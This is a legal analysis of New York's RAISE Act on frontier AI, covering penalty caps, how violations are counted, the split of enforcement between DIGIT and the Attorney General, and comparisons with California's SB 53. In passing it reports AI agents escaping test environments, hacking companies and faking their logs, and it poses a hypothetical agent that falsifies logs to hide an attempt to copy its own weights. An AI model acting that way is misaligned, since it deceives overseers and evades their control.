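| June 2025 bill | $10 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| Final text | $1 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | $3 million |

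Before the bill passed, its maximum penalties were changed from percentages of computing costs to fixed sums, which helped the biggest spenders most. The cap on a first violation stayed at $10 million for a developer that had spent $200 million on computing, but fell from $250 million to $10 million for one that had spent $5 billion.

Earlier amendments to California's SB 53 had also lowered the maximum penalty, from $10 million to $1 million, and added the exception for statements made in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. New York adopted both changes when Hochul used SB 53 as her model. Morrison Foerster says New York's lower caps bring the state closer to California.

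Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* lists the same four grounds for a suit in California. A company that writes one framework for both states and then fails to follow it could therefore face penalties in both. The combined maximum for the three violations in the table would be $10 million.

Within the caps, the size of the penalty depends on "the severity of the violation". The Act doesn't define severity or set a minimum penalty. A court would probably consider how much danger the violation created and whether it was deliberate. The defendant's wealth isn't obviously part of the violation's severity, so the Attorney General may find it hard to argue that a penalty should be larger because a smaller one wouldn't affect the company.

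For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about seventeen and a half hours of sales. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is less than half an hour of sales.

### How violations might be counted

Section 1427 doesn't specify how to count violations, and the total penalty can depend more on the count than on the caps. Suppose a company skips a round of testing that its framework promised, tells a newspaper that it did the testing, and leaves the required summary of results out of its transparency report. This would most naturally count as three violations, with a maximum penalty of $7 million.

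To reduce the penalty, the company could argue that a violation is "subsequent" only if it was committed after a court had already found a first, as with repeat offenders in criminal law. Each of the three violations would then carry a $1 million cap, for a total of $3 million. The company could also argue that all three were a single violation, which would cap the penalty at $1 million. This second argument looks weak, because the company could have skipped the test and still told the truth about it.

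If a company goes 90 days without publishing a framework, a court would probably count one violation, at least until the Attorney General had demanded the framework and the company had refused. The legislature set an express daily penalty in section 1428 for companies that don't register, but it wrote nothing similar in section 1427. The Attorney General might still claim a new violation each day, which would bring the maximum for the 90 days to $268 million.

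Penalties for false statements are harder to predict. If an executive makes the same false claim in ten interviews, the maximum penalty is $1 million if the claim counts as one violation and $28 million if each interview counts separately. The text doesn't settle which is right, so a company has good reason to correct a false claim before anyone repeats it.

### Can penalties this small deter anyone?

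Suppose a promised safety test would delay a release by a month and cost the company $50 million in sales. If the company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the Attorney General will find out and win, the expected penalty for skipping the test is at most $500,000, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

The June 2025 bill would not have changed that decision, because its expected penalty would have been at most $5 million. The March 2025 formula might have, because if the company had spent $2 billion on computing, the cap for a first violation would have been $100 million and the expected penalty could have matched the $50 million at stake. So the cut from $10 million to $1 million matters less for the largest companies than its critics suggest, since the legislature had already dropped the penalties most likely to influence them. It matters more for a company with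 $500 million in revenue. Three violations would have cost that company up to 14 percent of a year's revenue under the June 2025 bill, and would now cost up to 1.4 percent.

A company can budget for a legal risk when it knows the maximum cost and that cost is small, so the usual defense of low caps, that the money isn't the point, is not very convincing alone. Pandectes, which sells privacy-compliance software, defends SB 53 this way. It concedes that the law's $1 million cap may seem modest but argues that the law's real power is accountability, because breaking it becomes a legal risk as well as a reputational one.

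The argument from publicity is better. A complaint from the Attorney General would accuse a company of breaking a safety promise it wrote itself, and a trial could make internal emails and test results public. The company's staff, and the banks, hospitals and government agencies that buy AI services, would ask about the accusation. But a company could settle early, before the case becomes public, without admitting anything.

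Penalties for repeated violations also add up. A company that sent none of the four internal-use summaries due in a year could owe $10 million, enough to matter to a smaller company. Companies can also face liability beyond these penalties, as California's suit against OpenAI under the state's general business law shows.

The caps are probably high enough to make companies obey the duties that cost little, such as publishing a document or sending DIGIT a one-page report, because doing either is cheaper than any lawsuit. But the caps are too low to stop a rich company from breaking its framework when following it would delay an important release, which is when the framework matters most.

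### Smaller developers have duties without penalties

Small frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but section 1427 applies only to large developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that concealed a fatal loss of control over its model would violate the Act without facing a clear penalty under Article 44-B.

The gap can also cover a company that has recently become very large. Because the revenue test is based on the preceding calendar year, a developer with revenue of $450 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not count as large until 1 January 2028. The Attorney General couldn't use section 1427 against it for an incident it hid in December 2027. Growth this fast is common among AI companies.

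SB 53 has the same gap, and New York seems to have copied it along with the rest of the section. The June 2025 bill didn't have this gap, because it imposed duties only on "large developers" and let the Attorney General enforce them against the same companies. On paper, then, the final text imposes more duties on small developers than the June bill did.

A frontier developer is never a small business in the ordinary sense, since training a model with more than 10^26 operations costs many millions of dollars. This weakens the argument that the arrangement is needed to spare start-ups from fines that could ruin them. A lower cap for smaller companies would have protected them without leaving the duty to report incidents unenforced. The duty still has some force, because investors and customers often require a company to promise that it complies with the law. The Attorney General may also be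 able to use other statutes.

### Injunctions and other laws

The New York State Senate's text of the June 2025 bill expressly allowed "injunctive or declaratory relief" for violations of its main duties. A court could have ordered a company to withdraw a dangerous model, or declared that a planned release would be illegal. Under section 1427, if a company releases a model without the safeguards its own framework requires for release, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million in penalties while the model stays on sale.

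Two older laws may fill this gap. Section 349 of the General Business Law prohibits deceptive business practices. According to the New York State Senate's text, the Attorney General can seek an injunction under that section against someone who has engaged in such a practice "or is about to". The court can also grant preliminary relief before trial. A company that publishes a promise not to release a model without safeguards, and then prepares to release it without them, has arguably misled the public.

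Hochul signed a major expansion of section 349 on 19 December 2025, the same day she signed the RAISE Act. The expansion took effect on 17 February 2026, according to Wiggin and Dana's *New York's Fair Business Practices Act Significantly Expands State Consumer Protection Law* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act* (2026) explains that the Attorney General can now also challenge "unfair" and "abusive" practices and no longer has to show that the conduct was "consumer-oriented". Removing the "consumer-oriented" requirement could matter a great deal for frontier developers, because they sell much of their work to other businesses and write their frameworks mainly for regulators and experts.

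The new ban on unfair practices borrows the Federal Trade Commission's approach. Under that approach, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that people can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. Leaked customer data would easily meet that test. A model that might help a terrorist, but hasn't, would be a harder case because the Attorney General would need to show that the injury was likely.

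The other law is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent fraud or illegality in business. Its remedies include restitution, damages and injunctions, according to FindLaw's *People v. Nationwide Asset Services, Inc*, a case the Attorney General's office brought against debt-relief companies in 2009. Allen and Vacco (2024) add in *Understanding New York Executive Law § 63 (12) and its Potential Impact* that a company may also have to give up its gains or may lose its certificate to do business. They note that the office has used the law against businesses with little or no consumer contact, most famously in its case against Donald Trump.

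A developer could lose far more by giving up its gains than by paying the penalties under section 1427. If a company earned $80 million from a model that it released in breach of its framework, the Attorney General might ask for some or all of that money. The law also has no revenue threshold, so the Attorney General could use it against a smaller developer that repeatedly ignores its duties. A single missed report might not be enough, although the law's definition of "repeated" includes conduct that affects more than one person.

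A developer would have a serious reply, because a judge could infer that lawmakers wanted only fines. New York's legislature sometimes provides expressly for a law to work together with section 63(12). For example, another article of the General Business Law, as published by the New York State Senate, treats anyone who repeatedly violates it as having engaged in "persistent fraud or illegality" and expressly allows injunctions. The RAISE Act has no such clause, and its drafters removed the injunctions that the June 2025 bill had allowed.

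The Attorney General seems to have the stronger argument, because section 63(12) already applies to illegal business conduct in general, and each new statute doesn't have to authorize its use. Still, a judge who knew that the legislature had dropped the release ban might hesitate to order a model off the market. An order to publish a missing document or carry out a promised test would be easier to obtain.

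Section 1424 helps the Attorney General by making the Act's duties cumulative with those under other laws and preserving existing rights and remedies. Section 1427 creates no private right to sue over violations of the Act, but someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence, and might use the company's framework as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Section 1427 also preserves the company's ability to argue that another person or cause was responsible for the harm. That argument will rarely help in the Attorney General's suits, since most of them won't depend on who caused any harm.

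### The whistleblower alert

The Attorney General, Letitia James, began looking for evidence before the Act took effect. In September 2026 her office issued an alert urging workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through its online whistleblower portal. *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out* (Clark, 2026) described the state as "actively soliciting" complaints. The alert came shortly before Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, and Spangler discussed both in the context of a series of incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies.

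Workers can use the portal anonymously. According to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a report from the local news site FingerLakes1.com, the alert named no company or investigation. It listed other laws the office might enforce, including New York's SHIELD Act, which requires reasonable data security, and the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits hacking. These laws matter for tips about events in 2026 because the Attorney General can't seek RAISE Act penalties for conduct before 1 January 2027.

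The portal could be the best source of evidence about broken frameworks, because outsiders can see so little. But anonymity protects a worker only if the employer can't guess who knew about the problem, and a laboratory's team for testing biological risks may have only a few members. The March 2025 version of the bill allowed a penalty of up to $10,000 for each employee who suffered retaliation, payable to the employee. Under the final text, these workers must rely on other laws. New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of the Labor Law, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but it may not help someone who works in California.

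### The ASSET Unit

On 17 November 2026, 45 days before the RAISE Act takes effect, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead the Act's enforcement. StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026) reports that it will also develop policy proposals and give technical help to investigations elsewhere in the office. James said the unit would make sure that companies develop AI "safely and for the benefit of all New Yorkers".

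Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads the new unit, which is part of the same division. The unit will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026), also from FingerLakes1.com. The office was still hiring the unit's staff in November, and neither account gives the number of positions or the budget.

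The unit's location should help it use the RAISE Act together with the state's broader business laws, which an office limited to the Act could not do. Its first cases against frontier developers may well combine a claim under section 1427 with one under section 349 or section 63(12), because the older laws allow injunctions, which section 1427 does not, and larger sums.

The unit's other areas include privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. It will help enforce rules on how chatbots respond to users with suicidal thoughts, bans on distributing intimate images (including those made with AI), and a law on chatbot features that are unsafe for children, which takes effect in June 2027. The office also cited a law that requires advertisers to disclose when they use AI in place of human performers.

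Identifiable victims of scams and harmful chatbots complain regularly, but there may be no complaints when a frontier developer quietly skips a safety test. The unit could easily spend most of its time on scams and chatbots unless Phillips assigns some staff to read developers' frameworks and compare them with what the companies do.

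## How enforcement is divided between the two offices

DIGIT receives almost everything that developers must send the state, but for most breaches of the Act, only the Attorney General can penalize developers. The table lists the duties that Article 44-B places on large frontier developers, based on the New York State Senate's text of S. 8828. "Suit" means a civil action by the Attorney General. "Hearing" means a penalty that DIGIT imposes itself, after giving the company notice and a hearing. "Probably" marks a reading no court has tested.

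| Duty | Who receives the information | Who can penalize a breach | Procedure | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework | The public | Attorney General | Suit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Follow the framework | Nobody | Attorney General | Suit | Same |
| Review the framework every year | Nobody | **Nobody** | None | None |
| Publish a changed framework and the reason for the change within 30 days | The public | Attorney General | Suit | $1 million, then $3 million |
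| Publish a transparency report with each new model | The public | Attorney General | Suit | Same |
| Explain any redactions | The public | Attorney General, probably | Suit | Same |
| Keep the unredacted information for five years | Nobody | **Nobody** | None | None |
| Make no false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Not applicable | Attorney General | Suit | $1 million, then $3 million |
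| Report a critical safety incident within 72 hours | DIGIT | Attorney General | Suit | Same |
| Disclose an incident within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Attorney General, probably | Suit | Same |
| Send internal-use summaries | DIGIT | Attorney General | Suit | Same |
| File and renew a disclosure statement | DIGIT | **Both**, probably | Hearing, suit | $1,000 a day, plus $1 million, then $3 million |
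| Give correct information in the disclosure statement | DIGIT | **Both**, probably | Hearing, suit | Same |
| Pay a share of DIGIT's costs | DIGIT | DIGIT | Hearing | An amount equal to the assessments owed |
| Obey DIGIT's other rules | Depends on the rule | Attorney General if the rule requires a document, probably; otherwise **nobody** | Suit or none | $1 million, then $3 million, or none |

Small frontier developers have only some of these duties, and neither office can penalize them under Article 44-B.

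The penalty in section 1427 probably applies to the 24-hour duty. The section penalizes a failure to "report" an incident, while the duty is to "disclose" one, and a company could try to exploit the difference. But the 24-hour and 72-hour duties are in the same subdivision, and a court is unlikely to leave the more urgent one without a penalty.

### The referral clause

Section 1422(5) is the only formal link between the two offices in the Act. Under it, DIGIT "may" send incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies. In deciding, it can consider how severe an incident was, whether the danger continues, what other laws require and whether agencies need to coordinate. The wording is slightly stronger for the Attorney General, to whom DIGIT "shall consider" sending the documents "as appropriate".

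Davis Wright Tremaine correctly describes transmission to the Attorney General as discretionary. DIGIT only has to consider sending a report, and that duty is weak. The clause sets no deadline and doesn't require DIGIT to record its reasons or tell the Attorney General that a report exists, so an official could simply read a report and decide against sending it. New York courts can order an agency to perform a mandatory duty, but they don't normally tell it how to use its discretion, so a judge could at most order DIGIT to consider a referral. It is hard to see who would ask for that order, since the Attorney General wouldn't know about the report.

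DIGIT may also consider risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before sending anything. These risks will rarely be good reasons to keep a report from the Attorney General, whose office routinely handles confidential business records.

The clause is also limited to documents DIGIT has received. If a company conceals an incident completely, there is no report to refer. If DIGIT's staff notice that a developer's quarterly summary never came, they are free to tell the Attorney General's office, but the Act doesn't require them even to consider doing so.

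### How the Attorney General can learn of a breach

Even if the Attorney General receives no reports, the office can still see everything that developers must publish. Its ASSET Unit can compare each framework with the Act's ten subjects, check that each new model has a transparency report, and look for developers missing from DIGIT's list of registered developers. Workers can send tips through the office's whistleblower portal. Journalists and outside researchers may uncover incidents, as METR did when it found that OpenAI's agents had faked their logs. A developer could also satisfy the 24-hour duty by telling the Attorney General, since it can notify any appropriate law enforcement agency with jurisdiction.

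Most of these sources work well for missing or inadequate documents but badly for late incident reports, because the reports are confidential and an outsider may not know that one was due.

Once the Attorney General suspects a violation, the office is much better equipped than DIGIT to investigate it. Section 1427 contains no subpoena power, but two other laws allow the office to issue subpoenas before it sues: section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which covers repeated or persistent illegality in business, and section 349 of the General Business Law, which covers deceptive practices. A company under investigation for one late report might object that a single lapse is neither repeated nor deceptive. The office could still sue under section 1427 and demand documents and testimony in discovery.

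The Attorney General could also use these powers to get around the referral clause by subpoenaing a developer's own copies of what it sent to DIGIT, because the Act exempts the reports only from public-records requests. But New York courts expect some factual basis for an investigative subpoena, so a demand to every large developer for every report might fail, and the office would probably need a tip or a news story first.

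The Department of Financial Services sees the confidential reports, but it is unclear whether it can demand the records behind them. The Attorney General can demand those records but may not know that there is a reason to.

### Overlaps and doubtful cases

A developer that fails to file a disclosure statement may face penalties from both offices. Section 1428(5) makes DIGIT's penalties additional to any others under the article, and the only others are the Attorney General's, in section 1427. The wording about additional penalties would have little effect if failing to file could never lead to both. Drafters often add such wording out of caution, though, so this isn't conclusive.

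It is less clear whether the Attorney General can sue over false information in a disclosure statement. The office's power to sue over false statements covers only those about catastrophic risk and the framework, so a false list of owners falls outside it. The office would have to argue that a disclosure statement with a false list is not a "compliant document". That argument seems right if the error hides a major owner, but it is much less convincing for a misspelled name or an old office address.

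Section 1427 does not list a breach of a DIGIT rule as a ground for suit. The Attorney General can probably still sue when the rule requires a developer to publish, transmit or report a document, such as a rule to send DIGIT its framework. But if DIGIT required developers to keep their test records for five years and a company destroyed them early, neither office could clearly penalize it, because the company would have failed to keep the records rather than to publish, transmit or report them.

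DIGIT can avoid much of this problem by requiring developers, in its rules, not only to keep records but also to send a yearly certificate that they have kept them. A certificate that was never sent would then count as a missing document, and a false one would arguably not be compliant. The Department of Financial Services already uses this method in its cybersecurity rule, which requires the companies it regulates to certify each year that they complied or acknowledge that they did not.

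Only DIGIT appears able to penalize a company for not paying its assessment, since section 1427 doesn't mention payment. The Attorney General could still help collect the money, because a New York agency can ask the Attorney General to recover an unpaid bill in court. The Attorney General would then be acting as the department's lawyer and wouldn't need a ground for suit under section 1427.

DIGIT's decisions can also change what the Attorney General can sue over. If DIGIT agrees that a developer may send internal-use summaries every six months, the developer doesn't violate the Act by not sending one after three months. An Attorney General who didn't know about the agreement might investigate a developer that had complied with it.

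The offices could also disagree about what the Act means. Suppose a DIGIT employee tells a developer by email that one paragraph on outside testing is detailed enough, and the Attorney General later sues, claiming it isn't. The email would not bind the Attorney General, though a judge might well consider it when setting the penalty. A formal DIGIT rule would carry legal weight in the lawsuit, so developers have a good reason to ask DIGIT for formal rules.

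### A developer that never registers

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue in 2026 sells access to a frontier model in New York and files nothing by 1 January 2027. It is in breach from that day. DIGIT could detect the breach by comparing its list with the companies known to train the largest models.

DIGIT writes to the company in February. The company replies, without evidence, that its model took only 9 × 10^25 operations to train, which would put it below the threshold. DIGIT issues a formal notice on 1 March and holds a hearing in April. The official running the hearing can probably subpoena the training records, which show that later reinforcement learning took the total above 10^26.

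If DIGIT decides the case on 1 June and the company still hasn't filed, the company is 151 days late and owes $151,000. It also owes its share of DIGIT's costs if the department has billed it. The company could ask a court to overturn the decision, normally within four months. The Attorney General's office usually represents state agencies in such cases, so the office would probably defend DIGIT's penalty.

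The Attorney General could also sue for up to $1 million, which would bring the maximum to $1,151,000 before any assessment. The office would not need a referral because DIGIT's list is public. It would probably let DIGIT act first, since a judge might find two penalties for one missing form excessive. A suit would make more sense if the company paid the daily penalty and continued to ignore the law. Article 44-B gives neither office an express power to make the company stop operating in the meantime, although section 1428 prohibits operating without a statement.

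### An incident reported ten days late

Suppose a large developer's security team finds at 9 a.m. on Monday, 5 April 2027 that an agent has falsified its logs to hide an attempt to copy its own weights to an outside server. Assume these facts are enough for a reasonable belief that a critical safety incident has occurred. The report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 8 April. Managers argue for days about whether the agent was really deceptive, and the company does not report until 18 April.

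DIGIT has to review the report, but it may not be able to tell whether the report is late. The form must ask when the incident happened, but it doesn't have to ask when the developer learned of it. A developer that discovers a two-week-old incident and reports it the next day is on time. DIGIT could solve this by adding that question to the form, and section 1429 probably gives it the authority.

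Suppose DIGIT asks and the company answers vaguely. DIGIT can't fine the company for reporting late, so in June it refers the report to the Attorney General. The ASSET Unit obtains the security team's messages, which show what the team knew on 5 April. The Attorney General sues, and the court can impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The actual penalty would probably be much lower because the company did report and nobody was hurt.

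If DIGIT doesn't refer the case, there will probably be no penalty. The incident might appear in DIGIT's yearly report, but only in anonymized form, and the Act doesn't require DIGIT to send that report to the Attorney General. New York normally allows three years to sue for a penalty created by statute, so a report of the incident that stayed in DIGIT's files until the summer of 2030 would come too late to support a suit.

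The company would have met California's 15-day deadline, which would fall on 20 April if it discovered the incident on 5 April. A compliance team that follows California's deadline could easily violate New York's law without noticing.

The Act also gives a company that misses the deadline a reason to stay silent. If it realizes its mistake on the tenth day, reporting helps to prove its own violation, while saying nothing may keep the violation from being discovered. The Act has no leniency rule for late reports, though a court can take the report into account when it judges severity. The Attorney General would do well to announce in advance that penalties will be much lower for late reports than for concealed incidents.

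### A broken framework without an incident

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will review the results of biological-weapons tests before any release. In May 2027 the company releases a model two days before the committee meets. The committee later finds nothing wrong, and nobody misuses the model.

The company has still broken its framework but has no incident to report. DIGIT's public reporting channel doesn't clearly help either, because it is for critical safety incidents. DIGIT might find a clue in an internal-use summary if its dates don't match the release date, but those summaries concern risks from internal use and may not mention the committee.

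The Attorney General would most likely first learn of a possible violation from an employee's tip through the office's portal. The ASSET Unit would read the published framework to see what the company promised, then the transparency report, which must summarize the steps the company took to follow the framework. It would next obtain the committee's minutes and the messages about the release date.

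The breach alone carries a maximum penalty of $1 million. If the transparency report stated that the committee had approved the release, the false statement could count as a second violation, for a total of up to $4 million. The company would argue that the breach was technical and harmless. That is relevant to the size of the penalty, but section 1427 doesn't require harm for a violation.

A settlement seems more likely than a trial. New York law allows the Attorney General to accept an assurance of discontinuance, a written promise to stop an illegal practice, instead of suing. In negotiating one, the office could ask the company to change how it works, such as by strengthening the committee's role or bringing in an outside monitor, while section 1427 provides only for money.

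An article in the National Law Review predicted that changes of this kind would come from the Department of Financial Services. It advised developers to prepare for scrutiny as intense as the department's cybersecurity examinations, with detailed document requests and consent orders. But the article describes provisions from earlier versions of the bill, including whistleblower protections and a rule on distilled models, and its prediction doesn't fit the final text well. If a developer violates its own framework, the Attorney General is more likely to request the documents and negotiate the settlement.

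### The case for two offices

One argument for the division is that companies may speak more openly to an office that isn't preparing to sue them. American pilots, for example, have reported safety problems to NASA since 1976. NASA removes identifying details before sharing what it learns with the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend pilots' licenses. Frequent, informal contact with developers' safety staff could similarly help DIGIT learn how models fail.

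Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it, but New York gives developers no such protection. DIGIT has to consider sending a developer's report to the Attorney General, who can sue. A careful company will have its lawyers review every sentence before it goes to DIGIT. Dividing enforcement between two offices is therefore likely to make developers only slightly more open in formal reports, though it may help more with technical questions about how to fill in a form or design a test.

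A better argument for the division is that it makes enforcement harder for one politician to stop. If a future governor wanted to go easy on AI companies, perhaps to attract data centers or campaign donations, DIGIT might get few staff and adopt no rules, but the separately elected Attorney General could still sue any large developer that broke its published framework.

This check mostly works in one direction. DIGIT can't take over if an Attorney General loses interest, because its own penalties cover only registration and payment. It would still collect reports, but nobody would punish the violations they described. The law would be stronger if DIGIT could impose modest fines for late reports and missing summaries, which are easy to judge, and the courts handled disputes about frameworks.

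### The case against

The most serious weakness is that a referral can stall without anyone outside DIGIT knowing. This can happen even in good faith, because a small office may want to keep good relations with the few companies it deals with every week, or its staff may keep waiting for one more answer before they decide. The June 2025 bill avoided the problem by sending incident reports directly to the Attorney General.

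Dividing enforcement will also duplicate some work. If DIGIT's specialists conclude that a company's testing was inadequate, the Attorney General's lawyers will have to prove that again with evidence a court will accept. The offices could reduce this duplication by sharing experts, and the law doesn't appear to prevent DIGIT's staff from testifying in the Attorney General's cases.

The funding is also uneven. The assessments on large developers cover the cost of "administering the obligations" in the Act, which most naturally means DIGIT's work and not lawsuits by another office. On that reading, the developers pay for the office that collects their filings, while the ASSET Unit, which may have to fight them in court for years, has to compete for money with the Attorney General's other work.

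The division of responsibility is already unclear to outsiders. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the final text discusses the million-dollar penalties in the same paragraph as the department's new office and doesn't mention that the Attorney General has to sue for them. It also describes fines as "starting at" $1 million, which is the maximum for a first violation. EconoTimes explains the division correctly. Still, an engineer with a safety concern may well contact the wrong office if specialist lawyers can blur the two roles.

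On balance, dividing the work between two offices seems better than giving it all to either one. The department has little experience litigating AI safety cases, and the Attorney General's office isn't set up to process quarterly filings. The weak connection between the offices is a problem, but they could largely fix it without a new law.

### What an agreement between the offices could do

DIGIT and the Attorney General could agree in writing that DIGIT will send every incident report to the ASSET Unit the day it arrives. Section 1422(5) allows DIGIT to share reports at its discretion, and always sharing them looks like a permissible use of that discretion. The agreement could also require DIGIT to tell the unit when a summary is missing or when DIGIT has approved a different reporting schedule, and it could specify which office acts first against an unregistered developer.

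James joined Hochul and the Act's sponsors at a press conference on the Act's implementation on 21 September 2026, as a photograph in StateScoop shows. But neither StateScoop's nor EconoTimes' account of the ASSET Unit's launch mentions an agreement between the two offices about sharing reports or dividing cases. They may have an unannounced one, since agencies often treat such arrangements as internal.

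The one real drawback of a standing arrangement is that companies will write to DIGIT as if to a prosecutor, but they probably will anyway, since a referral is always possible. The better compromise might be to share all incident reports automatically and decide case by case whether to share internal-use summaries, because the summaries are meant to give the state an honest account of risks before anything goes wrong.

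### How California divides the work

California has a similar division, with an agency under the governor that receives reports and an elected Attorney General who sues.

| Task | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports and internal-use summaries | DIGIT | Office of Emergency Services |
| Register large developers | DIGIT | Nobody |
| Recommend changes to the definitions | DIGIT | Department of Technology |
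| Make general rules under the Act | DIGIT | Nobody |
| Penalize registration failures | DIGIT, and probably the Attorney General | Not applicable |
| Sue over frameworks, false statements and unreported incidents | Attorney General | Attorney General |

DIGIT, New York's receiving office, is stronger than an emergency agency because it can make rules and impose some fines. But an emergency agency already works with police, hospitals and fire departments, which helps if a report describes an attack in progress. DIGIT would have to find the right agency and pass the report on.

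California's Attorney General is better placed to learn about violations from inside a company. According to an alert from the accounting firm KPMG (2026), the office may pass on "reports from covered employees" as well as incident reports. SB 53, unlike the RAISE Act, protects these employees from retaliation.

Independent safety audits of AI models may soon give California another source of evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials in September 2026 to speed up a new system for these audits, according to StateScoop. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026) reports that the proposed second RAISE Act would require independent, state-licensed audits in New York. An auditor could find a skipped safety review that neither DIGIT nor the Attorney General would otherwise hear about. Such audits would help enforcement more than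 further penalties for missing documents.

The July 2026 incident at OpenAI gives some idea of how a division of roles works in a disputed case. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, read its own rule narrowly and concluded that the incident wasn't reportable, but the state still sued OpenAI in November. In New York, a similar conclusion by DIGIT wouldn't legally stop the Attorney General from suing a company over an unreported incident, but the company would certainly cite it in court.

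### Sharing reports with other states

Narayan proposed in September 2026 that states use an existing financial-regulatory platform to receive confidential frontier AI safety reports securely, and said New York could start without new legislation. The proposal takes advantage of New York's unusual choice of a financial regulator. State financial regulators already share systems such as the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, which they use to license mortgage lenders and money transmitters, so the Department of Financial Services wouldn't have to build a new system.

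The proposal addresses a real problem because the same internal model can be a danger in every state. Narayan's example is the July incident, which mostly involved a model that OpenAI had never released. If a developer described a similar failure in a summary for DIGIT, officials in other states would have an obvious interest in it. Sharing could also let California learn of an incident up to 12 days before its own deadline.

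Narayan is right that New York probably needs no new law to send the reports. Section 1422(5) refers to "other governmental entities" without limiting them to New York, and it lists the need to coordinate with other agencies as a reason to share. DIGIT would still have to protect internal-use summaries from unauthorized access, which is a reason to use an established system instead of email.

The harder problems concern the agencies that would receive the reports. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). But California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which isn't a financial regulator and wouldn't normally have an account on a platform built for financial regulators. Someone would have to give the office access or route the reports through California's financial regulator, whose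 staff have no role under SB 53.

Sharing reports with other states also makes it harder to keep them confidential. The exemption in section 1422 applies only to New York's Freedom of Information Law, because New York can't exempt a document from another state's public-records law. A journalist who couldn't get a report from New York might request California's copy. Federal law preserves confidentiality when financial regulators share information through the licensing system, but that protection was designed for officials who oversee mortgages and financial services, and it may not extend to an emergency agency that receives a report about an AI model. DIGIT could get a written commitment from each state before sending anything, or share only a short alert that identifies the kind of failure and omits the developer's secrets.

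## How federal law could replace or block New York's rules

The RAISE Act lets a developer meet New York's incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard, once DIGIT has approved one. DIGIT does not appear to have approved any yet. The Trump administration and some members of Congress want to override state AI laws altogether. The president's December 2025 executive order can't do that by itself, and Congress had not passed a law to do it by late November 2026.

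### Following a federal standard instead

The option is in section 1422(8) to (10) of the New York State Senate's text, and California's SB 53 has a similar one. It works as follows:

1. DIGIT adopts a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's incident-reporting standards must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" New York's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require reports to New York.
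2. A developer declares to DIGIT that it intends to comply by following the federal document.
3. When the developer sends an incident report to federal authorities, it sends DIGIT a copy at the same time.
4. To the extent that the developer meets the federal standard, it also complies with New York's reporting duty. If it fails to meet the federal standard, it violates the RAISE Act.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or DIGIT revokes the designation. DIGIT must revoke it if the federal document no longer qualifies.

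The fourth step can make voluntary guidance binding. Suppose DIGIT designates federal guidance that recommends a report on the causes of an incident within 60 days. A developer that has made the declaration would violate New York law by skipping that report, even though New York's own rules don't require a follow-up report. Developers therefore have little reason to opt into stricter guidance unless they already plan to follow it.

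No federal document seems to qualify as of early December 2026. The closest existing rules were written for cyberattacks, not for a model that deceives its own developer. The Securities and Exchange Commission gives public companies four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident after they decide it is material, and a 2022 law on critical infrastructure sets a 72-hour limit for reporting serious attacks.

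If Congress or a federal agency does write such a rule, DIGIT may find it hard to decide whether the rule is equivalent to New York's. A 15-day reporting deadline would plainly not be equivalent to 72 hours. But a federal rule might allow seven days and cover every theft of model weights, even those that harm nobody. That rule would be stricter than New York's about what must be reported but allow more time to report it, and section 1422 doesn't specify how to weigh the two differences.

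Revoking a designation could also be slow. If a federal agency extended its reporting deadline from 72 hours to 30 days, DIGIT would have to repeal its own regulation, normally after another public comment period. Until then, developers could arguably follow the 30-day deadline. DIGIT could avoid this by designating only one dated version of the federal document.

The option replaces only the duties in section 1422(3), which are the 72-hour report and the 24-hour disclosure of imminent danger. A developer that uses it must still publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports, avoid false statements, send internal-use summaries, register and pay its share of DIGIT's costs.

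### What the executive order does

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, eight days before Governor Hochul signed the June 2025 bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the US attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. States whose AI laws are deemed "onerous" also lose access to a federal broadband program's funding for purposes other than building networks.

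An executive order instructs federal agencies. It does not repeal state law, so a developer that ignored the RAISE Act could not use the order as a defense. State law gives way if it conflicts with an act of Congress or a regulation Congress authorized, or if a court finds it unconstitutional. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in December 2025 that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

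The funding condition puts pressure on New York. The state could keep the Act and lose the money, or argue in court that only Congress can attach such a condition to the program. Broadband Breakfast's review of the year, published on 29 November 2026, doesn't report that New York has lost any funds.

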